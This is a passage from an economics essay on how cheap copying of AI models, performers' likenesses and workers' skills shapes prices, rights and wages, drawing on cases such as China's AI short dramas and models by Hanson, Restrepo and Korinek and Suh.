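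But most customers rely almost entirely on one AI model at any one time. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. A small lead can therefore win nearly all of a customer's spending, as Rosen's model predicts, though the next release can take it away.

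Menlo Ventures' *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) put companies' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a growing market. Ramp's index rose only 1.65% in October 2026, or about 22% at an annual rate. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, saw this as one of several signs that assumptions of rapid growth were starting to break down, but one month is too short to settle whether they were.

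A developer with this much revenue may still earn little rent, because if its lead lasts only a few months, it has to pay for its next AI model almost at once. According to Epoch AI, spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. In Korinek and Ng's model, by contrast, the innovator pays for one invention and then earns its share of revenue for as long as demand lasts. Suppose an AI model earns $300 million a month above its running costs while it leads. A two-year lead would bring in $7.2 billion, but a four-month lead would bring in $1.2 billion, which may not cover the training of the next model.

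### Why buyers still pay for the best

Open-weight models cost about a tenth as much as closed models, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of usage on OpenRouter in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to a quarter by December. If test scores measured everything customers care about, closed models would have lost nearly all their business.

Demirer and colleagues offered two explanations. Test scores may miss real differences in ability, and buyers may trust open-weight models less because of their brand, handling of private data or lack of customer support. They also found signs that customers see some models as quite distinct products. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took business mainly from older versions of Sonnet and hardly affected other companies' models.

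Another reason is that a mistake can cost far more than the model does. Suppose the best model costs $5 for a programming task and fails 10% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 50 cents and fails 20% of the time. Each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix, which costs $75.

| | Price | Average cost of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | $5.00 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| Open-weight model | $0.50 | $15.00 | $15.50 |

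The best model costs ten times as much as the open-weight model but is still the better buy. Its higher quality is worth $7.50 a task here, so its seller could charge up to $8. If a failure cost only $5 to fix, as it might in translating a product description, the higher quality would be worth 50 cents a task and the open-weight model would be a much better buy.

AI usage fits this reasoning. On OpenRouter, programmers chose the most capable models on average, and translators chose some of the least capable. People working on search engine optimization paid about $1.40 per million input tokens, while translators paid 17 cents. The median token in December 2025 came from a model that scored 0.44 on the index, when the best available model scored more than 0.7.

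In Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, customers who gain little from AI will move to cheap open-weight models, and those who gain a lot will stay. The developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their business between providers. Premium prices can then last for some time at the top of the market after competition has removed them elsewhere.

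How long they last depends on how large the quality gap remains. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that the gap will shrink because compute has diminishing returns. Under the standard scaling law they used, ten times as much training compute removes only about 30% of the text-prediction error that more compute can remove. They compared a developer that increases its training budget 3.6-fold every year with one that always spends $1,000. For both, better chips and methods mean that a dollar buys about four times as much effective compute each year. The richer developer's lead grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it starts shrinking after about ten years.

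They also found that the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall on a widely used knowledge test. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. Epoch AI concluded that a fixed level of ability could not give any company a lasting advantage.

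Gundlach and colleagues pointed out limits to their argument. It treats AI models as learning to predict human writing, but developers increasingly train them by trial and error on tasks or on AI-generated material, and nobody knows whether returns diminish in the same way there. A small gap in accuracy also matters more in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a system that gets each step right 90% of the time.

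Contests are another exception, because winning depends on being better than the opponent. Suppose two companies are fighting over $1 million in court, and a slightly better AI system would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. That improvement is worth $20,000 to either side, however good both systems already are. If both sides buy the better system, their chances return to 50% and the seller keeps what they paid.

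## Who owns the copy and who is paid for it

Competition limits how much a copy can earn, but the money goes to whoever has the right to sell the copy. This may be the performer, her employer, or a company that bought the rights to her face before she was well known. If nobody can stop others from copying her, she may be unable to charge for copies.

Suppose Mei acts in ten short dramas a year for $2,000 each. A digital replica of her could appear in 300 a year for five years. A drama with her replica earns $300 more than one with an invented face, which producers can generate for free. The replica is therefore worth $90,000 a year, or $450,000 over five years.

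| Arrangement | What the replica earns Mei | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mei licenses each use | Up to $450,000 | Producers, if she charges less than $300 a drama |
| Mei sells all rights once, while unknown | $450 | The buyer |
| Mei's employer owns the replica | Nothing beyond her salary | The employer |
| Anyone may copy Mei | Nothing | Producers at first, then viewers as producers compete |

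A price as low as $450 can be fair on the day Mei signs. Suppose her face goes on to earn $450,000, but only one unknown actor in a thousand has a face that earns that much, and the others earn nothing. A buyer who pays $450 each for a thousand faces breaks even. If the contract instead gave each actor half of what her face earned, the buyer could offer only $225 in advance. Mei would get $225,225, and the other 999 would get $225 each, half as much as from an outright sale. Actors who need the money now might well prefer the $450.

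Mei can't save her old job by refusing to be copied, because a producer who uses an invented face gives up $300 but avoids paying her $2,000 fee and the cost of filming. The right to refuse is valuable mainly because it lets her charge for permission. If anyone may copy her, her best hope is that fame brings paid in-person appearances, as it did for touring musicians.

### China's short dramas

Chinese short dramas are serials made for phones, usually in episodes of a minute or two. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 new ones in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the total for 2025. Producers had used AI to make 95% of them, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Workers Are Being Forced to Create AI Versions of Themselves* (2026). TMTPost's *AI Is Mass-Producing Stars* (2026) gives a total of 430,000 for the first eight months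 of the year, more than 90% of them AI productions, but names no source. The two counts are compatible if output rose from about 43,000 a month in the first quarter to about 60,000 a month from April to August. Neither count shows how many of the dramas had no human actors.

AI music made up a large share of uploads and a tiny share of listening, but AI dramas have found an audience. In May, 89 of the 100 most popular animated dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were made with AI, according to the data firm DataEye. "The Girl Who Was Laid Off", an AI drama released in June, passed 200 million plays on a single platform, according to Li's (2026) Chinese column, *The Age of Digital Star-Making Arrives*.

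Making a minute of drama with AI costs 600 to 800 yuan ($90 to $120), about a tenth as much as filming people. Greg Wollner, an actor and producer in Beijing, told Tech Times UK that he went from three productions a week to none after ByteDance, Douyin's owner, launched the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February. A Peking University study estimated that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, so many others could be in his position.

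Producers still buy real faces to build AI performers. Since the spring, recruiters in actors' chat groups have offered 100 to 1,500 yuan (about $15 to $220) for a face, Li reported, while professional actors have asked for 500 to 6,000 yuan. Most of these deals are single payments for permanent rights. One recruiter offered 100 yuan for two or three photographs and a signature, and said it would take ten minutes. Reporters who went undercover in a recruiting group found that buyers graded faces from A+ to C. Of 19 people who signed within a week, 18 got a B or a C.

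The buyers may earn little on a typical face, as in Mei's example, but the occasional hit is worth a lot. Fang Taozi, the invented heroine of "The Girl Who Was Laid Off", has 558,000 followers on Douyin, and her managers charge 168,000 to 258,000 yuan for an advertisement. The top price, for the longest advertisements, would buy 172 faces at 1,500 yuan each. Brands told reporters that they liked her because she causes no scandals, has no schedule to work around and can appear any number of times. But her first advertisement, in which she praised contact lenses as comfortable to wear all day, came down within days, after viewers asked how someone without eyes would know.

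Stars have obtained better terms. In April 2026 the video platform iQiyi announced a library of AI performers and said that more than 100 artists had signed up. Several, including the actors Zhang Ruoyun and Yu Hewei, denied signing anything about AI. iQiyi then explained that artists in the library were only willing to discuss AI projects, and that each project and role needed separate negotiation and permission. If so, these stars license each use, which is the best arrangement for Mei. They could object in public and be heard, unlike the people selling their faces for 100 yuan.

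The actress Qi Wei went further when she introduced her digital double, Han Qingxia, in August. She granted only a limited license and worked as a producer on the double's expressions and movements. She compared the double to the master recording of a song, in which several parties have an interest, and said she hoped for a system that would share the income with the creators who work on the double. No published figures show what she earns.

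Other companies have avoided paying performers. Mango TV, a streaming platform, launched five invented AI performers in October and kept ownership, management and commercial rights, so it does not have to share the income, but the performers started with no fans. Inventing a performer can also come close to copying real ones without permission. Viewers said that Lin Xiyan, an AI actress created earlier by the studio Yaoke Media, looked like several real actresses, including Zhao Jinmai and Zhang Zifeng. When a face slightly resembles several people, none of them has an obvious claim to payment.

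Some performers have a right to refuse a digital copy but can't realistically use it. A well-known host of a Chinese children's show told reporters, "I was pretty much pinned against a wall." The host said that in April the company pushed for approval of a virtual double, with the risk that the work would otherwise go to actors who agreed to one.

### Rights in a face and a voice

If Mei has a right over her likeness, others can't copy her without her permission, but she can still sell that right cheaply. Laws that limit what she can sign away in a contract address this problem.

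In mid-2026, the United States had no general federal right over a person's voice and likeness. The NO FAKES Act would create one, and the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The bill still needed to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. It would require online platforms to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The version introduced in 2025 would have limited most licenses from living people to ten years, which would rule out permanent sales like those in China.

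The federal law requiring platforms to remove intimate deepfakes has little to do with paid work, but some state laws are more relevant. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness. California and New York laws that took effect in January 2025 cover contracts that let a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A ten-minute contract allowing any use would probably fail this test, but a company could still buy Mei's rights for $450 with a contract that listed the uses.

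The American screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in 2023 and won rules requiring consent and pay when studios use digital replicas, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes. If a studio makes a replica with an actor's help and uses it in the same film for scenes she would have acted, it pays her for the days those scenes would have taken. If it builds a replica from old footage, it needs her consent and has to negotiate the price with her. If it uses an invented performer, it has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The agreement, which ran until June 30, 2026, paid the person whose performance the studio had copied, unlike the musicians' recording fund of the 1940s, which paid for live concerts.

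Requiring producers to pay an actor's own rate for her replica protects her only while they need her in particular. At $2,000 a drama, nobody would use Mei's replica, because using an invented face instead would reduce the producer's income by only $300. She would earn more under a rule that let her charge less.

Denmark's government introduced a bill on October 8, 2026 that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's looks or voice without their consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the bill covers all citizens and also protects artists against imitations of their performances. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) notes that it would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation amounts to seriously dangerous misinformation.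 The bill was not in force in early December, as the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year.

The bill, which follows a June 2025 agreement among nine parties, has been delayed. Denmark's culture ministry warned at the time of the agreement that performers could be hit hard now that most people can easily copy their voices and looks. A 2025 draft, which the European performers' rights organization AEPO-ARTIS published in English as *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), would have taken effect on March 31, 2026, but a later draft moved the date to July 1. Under the earlier draft, performers would have had to sue for compensation in civil court, and copiers would have faced no criminal penalty, as the law firm Lindahl explained in *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. A famous singer can afford to sue, but Mei would be unlikely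 to do so over a $300 use, so her protection would depend largely on how quickly platforms remove the copies.

### Employees and "distillation"

Many employees have skills that their employer would like to keep after they leave. Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, uses "distillation" to mean feeding a worker's emails, chats, documents, meeting transcripts and code reviews into an AI system that reproduces her working style and judgment. American law seems to offer workers several defenses, but Chen argues that these amount to a "rights mirage" because none of them gives workers real control.

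Privacy law restricts only some intrusive ways of collecting information. American workplace privacy rules also vary by state, as *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) describes. A Maine law, for example, requires employers to disclose surveillance and lets employees refuse access to their personal accounts, but it doesn't protect the ideas in their work email.

European workers have broader data rights, but those rights don't cover the copy. Under the EU's data protection law, a worker can take the data she provided with her. The right doesn't extend to what the company has derived or inferred from that data, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026), and a trained copy arguably falls into that category. She can ask the company to delete her records, but employment, tax and audit rules may require it to keep them. The EU's AI Act requires companies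 to keep records only for high-risk systems, and those records cover the system, not the people it learned from.

Intellectual property law tends to favor the employer. A company normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, and copyright doesn't protect a way of working. Trade secret law lets a worker use her general skill and experience in her next job, but it doesn't stop her old employer from using them too. Chen argues that the right of publicity rarely helps ordinary workers. A company can copy a support agent and name the copy "Helper" without using her name or face.

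Contract law could fill these gaps, but only if the worker can bargain. When the clause permitting the copy is part of a standard employment contract, a worker who refuses to sign usually has to look for another job. Chen therefore sees consent as a formality that makes an agreement between unequal parties legally valid.

In China, cloning an employee may violate her personality rights, and data law lets companies process staff data without consent only where personnel management requires it. But she would have to prove that the company trained a system on her data in particular, which is extremely difficult, according to Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026).

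Chen also expects distillation to hurt employers, as workers resist, share less of what they know and invest less in their skills. These are predictions, but there are early signs of resistance. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a tool that strips the useful content from a worker's written know-how. For example, it turned advice to open a feature article with a person's dialogue or a critical decision into the remark that an opening "can take different forms". Deng, a law graduate, said the tool was meant to give the company something that looks professional while the worker keeps her knowledge.

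### The case for the employer

Employers have good arguments for owning the copy. They paid for the work, the tools and often the mistakes the employee learned from. A copy also usually draws on many people, as the support system trained on thousands of agents' chats did, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

Giving each contributor a separate right to withdraw her records could prevent a useful copy from being made. Suppose copying the skills of ten report writers would bring a company $100,000 and cost it $50,000. If each writer asks for $6,000 to leave her records in, the company would have to pay $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 it would clear. It drops the project, and the writers get nothing.

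Higher wages might also compensate employees for signing away the rights to their copies. If a company expects to earn $10,000 from a new employee's copy, it can offer her up to $10,000 more to join, and competition from rivals pushes it to do so. This works for someone who has several offers and knows what she is signing away, but it does little for an employee who took the job ten years ago, when nobody could copy her.

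Under American law, an employer enforcing a noncompete agreement, which stops people from leaving to work for a competitor, has to show a legitimate interest, such as protecting confidential information or customer relationships. The Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced?* explains that a wish to avoid competition doesn't count. If the same standard applied to copies, an employer could easily justify keeping one that knows its customers and prices. It would be harder to justify keeping a copy of a negotiator's ability to read a room, since that skill would have left with her. Drummonds (2016) raised much the same question about human memory in *Business Law Fall Forum Introduction*, asking who controls what employees know and how far the law should help them take it elsewhere.

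Chen's article recommends notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, and compensation, but not a ban. Unions have won a few such terms. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, for example, prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The employer's strongest argument against compensation is that a company can't pay hundreds of contributors without knowing who contributed what. This applies less to the copy of a single veteran, whose records the company can easily identify.

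Caixin Global reports that some Chinese experts propose "data dividends", which would treat each recorded collaboration between a worker and a machine as an asset that earns the worker a share. Paying for each record would reward quantity, much as the streaming pool rewards plays, and would tempt people to pad their records. Paying for results would be fairer, but the company would have to measure how much worse the copy becomes without a given worker's records. It would have little reason to do so unless a law or a union contract required it.

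## Wages when the best worker is an AI system

A right to share in the earnings of their own copies does not help workers whose employers replace them with a general AI system, because that system is not a copy of any particular person. The employer only compares the worker's pay with the cost of running the system.

### An economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson studied this comparison in the 1990s by imagining a scan of a human brain so detailed that a computer running it behaves as that person would. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) gives the example of a contract lawyer who has become software and doesn't mind having copies of herself around. A lender pays for the hardware to run a copy, and the copy repays the loan from its fees. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay. Copying stops when the pay is only just enough for another copy to find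 life worth living. One willing lawyer can lower pay across the whole trade, and a large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of her.

Hanson told Gizmodo that pay for each type of job would fall to the sum of three costs: renting the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete. Suppose the hardware costs $2 an hour, and training for a job costs $1 million and stays useful for a year. Training then adds five cents an hour if 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours that year, but $50 an hour if the economy needs only ten copies. Common jobs would therefore pay little more than the hardware costs, while rare specialties could pay much more.

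Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expected almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. He put the number of people copied at a few hundred in interviews with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy and with Horgan (*When Simulations Replace Reality*).

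These few hundred would win most of the jobs but would not earn a star's hourly pay. In a passage Econlib quotes from the book, Hanson explained that easy copying makes the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being smarter or healthier disappears. Some groups of copies would be much larger than others, but individual copies would earn about the same. Ordinary humans would have to retire and live on what they own.

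Hanson assumed competitive markets, little regulation and enough people willing to be copied. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulation arrived. That now looks wrong, because nobody has emulated a human brain and AI systems built in other ways already do skilled professional work. But his wage argument only requires workers that are cheap to copy, so it also applies to AI. An AI worker's earnings go to whoever runs it, though, while an emulated lawyer would earn her own wages.

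### Copying teams and managers

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how groups of copies could outperform single ones. An employer could save a worker's state when she is rested and fully briefed, then start a new copy from it for each short task. This might increase output several times over on tasks that take under an hour. Trainers could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and use the best result as the template for the next generation. Both methods involve deleting huge numbers of copies, so Shulman expected competition to favor minds willing to sacrifice themselves for their group.

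Shulman also pointed out that a group that copied itself without limit would gain little from its improvements, because the extra copies would drive its pay down to the cost of hardware. The group could keep a profit by making fewer copies. Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour per copy, and employers would pay almost $52 an hour for the first copy and a dollar less for every further 1,000 copies. At 50,000 copies the wage falls to $2 and the group makes no profit, but if it stops at 25,000, the wage is $27 and it makes a profit of $625,000 an hour. An AI developer with the only system good enough for a job can do the same by setting its price at $27. Either way, the profit lasts only until a rival offers a worker or system about as good.

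*What fully automated firms will look like* extends the idea of copying workers to managers and whole teams, though Patel gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. A company could copy a small team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee about 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers and report what they learned to a central copy. The copies would share the company's goals, so they would not pursue their own interests at its expense.

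Uniform management has drawbacks. If the original misjudges a market, 30,000 copies will probably misjudge it too. Hanson warned in 1994 that copies of one person might do badly in trades that depend on creativity, because they think alike. Patel himself noted that shareholders would find it harder to hold the central copy to account, because it would know nearly everything while they would know no more than they do now.

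In this kind of company, the expensive jobs are those that justify the most compute. Patel imagined Google spending $100 billion a year on compute for its central executive to simulate rivals, regulators and five-year plans. As in the assignment model, the largest company gains most from a slightly better chief executive. The 0.016% improvement that Gabaix and Landier estimated would be worth $800 million to a company worth $5 trillion. The largest company would therefore buy the most compute for its top job, but the money would go to the compute supplier instead of an executive.

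### The most a person can charge

When an AI worker does a job equally well, a person cannot charge more than the compute for the same output costs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this limit for a whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist, also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. For a single job, the highest hourly wage is

*w* = *q* × *k* × *p*

where *q* is how much work the person does in an hour, *k* is the server time an AI system needs for one unit of that work, and *p* is the price of an hour on the server.

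Suppose Ines reviews four contracts an hour. An AI system reviews them equally well and completes five per hour of server time, so *k* is 0.2.

| | Expensive compute | Cheap compute |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a server hour | $50 | $5 |
| Cost of an AI review | $10 | $1 |
| The most Ines can earn in an hour | $40 | $4 |

If Ines could earn $15 an hour in another job, she would leave once a server hour cost less than $18.75. A more efficient AI system would lower the limit on her wage just as cheaper servers would. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, Ines would move from the first column to the second in less than a year.

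A colleague who reviews eight contracts an hour can earn twice as much as Ines. The colleague's pay is proportional to her output, like a bricklayer's, so she earns no superstar premium.

The limit on a person's pay is higher if they do better work than the AI system. If the AI system's mistakes cost a client $3 more per contract than Ines's do, she can charge up to $13 a contract when compute is expensive and $4 when it is cheap. At four contracts an hour, that is $52 or $16 an hour. With cheap compute, three-quarters of her pay comes from the higher quality of her work, and she loses that part once the AI system's work is as good as hers.

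Many people can do more than one job, and Restrepo showed that their pay depends on whichever of those jobs takes an AI system the most compute, which may not be the one people find hardest. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, noted that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation but probably takes a human brain the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation. An accountant's best-paid option might therefore be a job that uses none of her training.

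### Why scarce compute keeps wages up

The price of compute depends on what else people could do with it. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of server time to produce either $50 of drug research or five contract reviews, while Ines can produce either $1 of research or four reviews in an hour. Moving the server from research to contracts would give up $10 of research per review, so it is worth paying people up to $10 a review to keep the server on research. Ines gives up only 25 cents of research per review, so she has what economists call a comparative advantage in contracts. She can earn up to $40 an hour reviewing them, even though the AI system is better at both jobs.

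Ines's pay depends on the last server hour still adding $50 worth of research. As companies build more servers, they use up the best projects, and the last hour might add only $5. A contract review is then worth $1, and she can earn at most $4 an hour.

Humans and AI can do the same work even under comparative advantage, though people often take it to mean that they will specialize in different work. In the economist David Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes. Restrepo pointed out that if one country is large enough, it makes both goods and its own costs set their relative price. An AI sector with plenty of compute is in that position. It would also have to do some essential work, such as growing food or producing energy, because the number of people is fixed and the economy would stop growing if that work were left entirely to them. Comparative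 advantage still gives Ines something useful to do, but her pay may not be enough to live on.

### When compute becomes abundant

Korinek and Suh modeled an economy in which AI gradually becomes able to do every task that people can, a point they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Production requires many small tasks, and machines take over the simplest first. Early automation raises wages because each worker has more machines to work with. As automation continues, people crowd into the tasks that remain.

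The model starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labor and with machines able to do 61% of tasks. If nobody built more machinery, another worker would be worth no more than another machine once machines could do 82% of tasks, because each remaining task would then have as many people as each automated task had machines. If the stock of machinery doubled, this would happen at 90% instead. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machinery keeps up with automation.

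| Simulated scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress on the harder tasks | They collapse, then start rising again around year nine |

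The dates depend on numbers that Korinek and Suh chose to illustrate the model, so they are not forecasts. The last scenario shows that a wage collapse could be temporary if some tasks are never automated. But when the model includes an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages still eventually fall to the return on machinery.

Restrepo more hopefully concluded that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Any representative group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before, so the AI economy must pay them at least that much. The argument fails if the group also needs land or energy that data centers are bidding for. Restrepo acknowledged this but expected AI to increase the supply of such resources.

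Korinek and Suh's result and Restrepo's conflict less than they seem to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, partial automation raises wages, but they collapse to their pre-automation level once everything is automated. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all, so his result doesn't guarantee that people will keep today's wages.

Restrepo also found that wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, AI takes over work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery takes effect at once, and pay in a trade drops suddenly when AI can do the trade's last remaining task.

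The owners of compute do best while it is scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, compute at first earns a far higher return than other machinery, so all new investment goes into it until the returns are equal. They caution that this may take a long time.

### The input that cannot be copied

When workers are cheap, whatever they need to work with becomes more valuable. In *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021) add a third input, B, to labor and capital. B is scarce, and digital technology cannot duplicate it.

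Suppose each new product brings in $100,000 and needs ten staff and one designer with good judgment. A country with 500 staff and 60 designers can launch 50 products, which leaves ten designers without work. Designers undercut one another, so the staff can earn up to $10,000 each per product. Then AI workers add the equivalent of 1,000 staff. There are now enough staff for 150 products but still only 60 designers, so the staff undercut one another and each designer can take most of the $100,000. Output rises only 20%, from 50 products to 60, even though the number of staff has tripled.

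Benzell and colleagues used this idea to explain why productivity, ordinary wages and interest rates were weak during the decades when digital technology spread. If robots had simply replaced workers, companies should have borrowed heavily to buy robots, which would have raised interest rates. In this model the gains go to the owners of B, who may be exceptionally able people, companies with practices that are hard to imitate, or owners of a network that everybody already uses.

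The number of workers in this group can be estimated because very high incomes follow a power law, while ordinary wages follow a different pattern. The best fit put about 3% of American workers in the "superstar economy" throughout 1980–2016, while the group's share of national income almost doubled. B was also measured as the income left after ordinary wages, taxes and a normal return on capital. That remainder includes monopoly profits, so the measure cannot separate rare talent from a lack of competition.

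If an AI system learned to do the designers' work and could be copied, the country could launch 150 products, and the money would go to the owner of the next scarce input. Patel expects that input to be intellectual property more often. General Motors, for example, could copy engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving system and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

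### The pay of star AI researchers

AI researchers are in a similar position to the designers because they decide how to use scarce compute. Epoch AI estimated that their annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a leading laboratory. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Besides the superstar effect, Epoch AI suggested that stars earn this much because laboratories believe they are racing for an enormous prize, so a small advantage may be worth a great deal. Its other reasons were that stars know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run and that many of them manage teams.

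In May 2026, Epoch AI expected stars' pay to keep rising because more people will use each improvement and good researchers will direct growing numbers of AI agents. Better agents therefore make a star more valuable as long as they cannot replace her judgment. In the earlier example of ten experiments, an AI agent that writes all the code lets the laboratory test the star's ideas sooner. If an agent learns something from only two of the ten experiments, as a very good researcher would, the star still does better because she learns something from three.

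Her premium ends when an AI system can choose experiments that yield three insights. The laboratory could then run that system for the cost of compute, and her pay could drop within months of its peak, as in Restrepo's account of a trade losing its last task. Her pay might fall less if she notices something the system misses and adds a fourth insight, or if a rival hires her for what she knows about her old laboratory's experiments.

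A thousand copies of one top researcher would not make research a thousand times faster. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which each additional researcher adds much less than the last, because researchers of equal ability find many of the same ideas. Copies of one person would probably overlap even more, and they would still have to share the same limited set of experiments.

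### Paying extra for a human

Some customers may pay more because a person does the work. A person can then charge at most the cost of the compute plus that premium. Suppose a therapist sees one client an hour, and clients would pay $30 more to talk to a human than to an equally helpful AI system. If compute is nearly free, that $30 is almost her whole wage.

The evidence on how much people will pay to have a person do the work is mixed. Audiences still pay high prices for concerts when they can hear the same songs at home for almost nothing, and Harvard students wanted to meet their professor instead of his AI double. But most cinema audiences accepted recorded music in place of an orchestra, and many Deezer users have AI-generated songs in their libraries without knowing it.

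*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong 2026) argues that some work will stay human however cheap compute becomes. A doctor who has helped many patients through bad news draws on experience that no training text contains. As AI makes other things cheap, people will spend more of their money on such work, and wages for it will rise. IKEA, for example, introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was soon handling about 47% of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior designers, who brought in about €1.3 billion.

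Wong also scored 746 occupations on how much they involve dealing with people. Occupations with more personal contact scored higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.54. Adjusting for how much complex thinking each job requires reduced the correlations to between 0.05 and 0.22. The usual measures therefore capture little about personal contact, and can rate nurses and office clerks as similarly exposed.

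This shows that jobs differ in ways the usual measures miss, but it doesn't show that buyers will pay more for a human. IKEA did not test its designers against an AI designer of equal quality. Wong also cites a 2023 trial in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem that drew on an interview with an executive, but much better AI models have come out since. Human work is permanent in Wong's model because Wong assumes that AI has no access at all to this kind of experience.

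Restrepo instead assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists, never got tired and knew its patients perfectly. He also asks whether they would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. His argument is persuasive where people want a result, such as a cure, but less so where they are paying for another person's presence, as at a funeral.

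Even a lasting preference for human workers might not support many of them. If customers spend $1 trillion a year on work done by people, 20 million workers could earn $50,000 each, but 100 million would earn $10,000. Most of the money may also go to a few workers. Concert revenue is concentrated this way because fans want to see particular singers.

### Legal responsibility and physical work

Governments can reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs" such as judge, priest and lawmaker, which a society may keep human even when machines could do them. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages rising. They doubt that all of these jobs would last. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting humans decide whether people go free.

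Elsewhere, the law may require only that a person take responsibility. Suppose a lawyer has to sign every contract, and checking an AI system's review takes three minutes. One lawyer could sign 20 contracts an hour instead of the four Ines reviews now, so 200 lawyers could do the work of 1,000. The other 800 would compete for the same work and push down the fee, unless cheaper contracts led clients to order far more of them. Liability would slow this down, because lawyers who have to pay for mistakes will want to check more carefully.

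A government could also slow automation in general. Korinek and Suh simulated a policy that does this from year 14 of their 20-year scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of what it could have produced.

In physical work, the wage limit also includes the cost of a machine. If a robot that did a plumber's job equally well cost $200,000 and worked 2,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $20 an hour. With another $5 an hour for compute and repairs, a plumber could charge up to $25. If the robot's price halved, the limit would fall to $15. Plumbers face no such limit until a robot can do the job, but their pay could fall earlier if enough displaced office workers learn the trade.

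## Income distribution across the whole economy

Cheap copying can widen or narrow income gaps within and between occupations. It can also move income from workers to the owners of copies, and from countries that buy copies to countries that sell them. One gap can narrow while another widens. For example, AI might make junior and senior lawyers almost equally productive while the savings go to their firm's partners or to an AI developer abroad.

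### Equal workers, unequal firms

In most experiments, AI narrows gaps between people doing the same task, as it did among the support agents. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers in seven, including studies of coding, legal work and taxi driving, and widened it in the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

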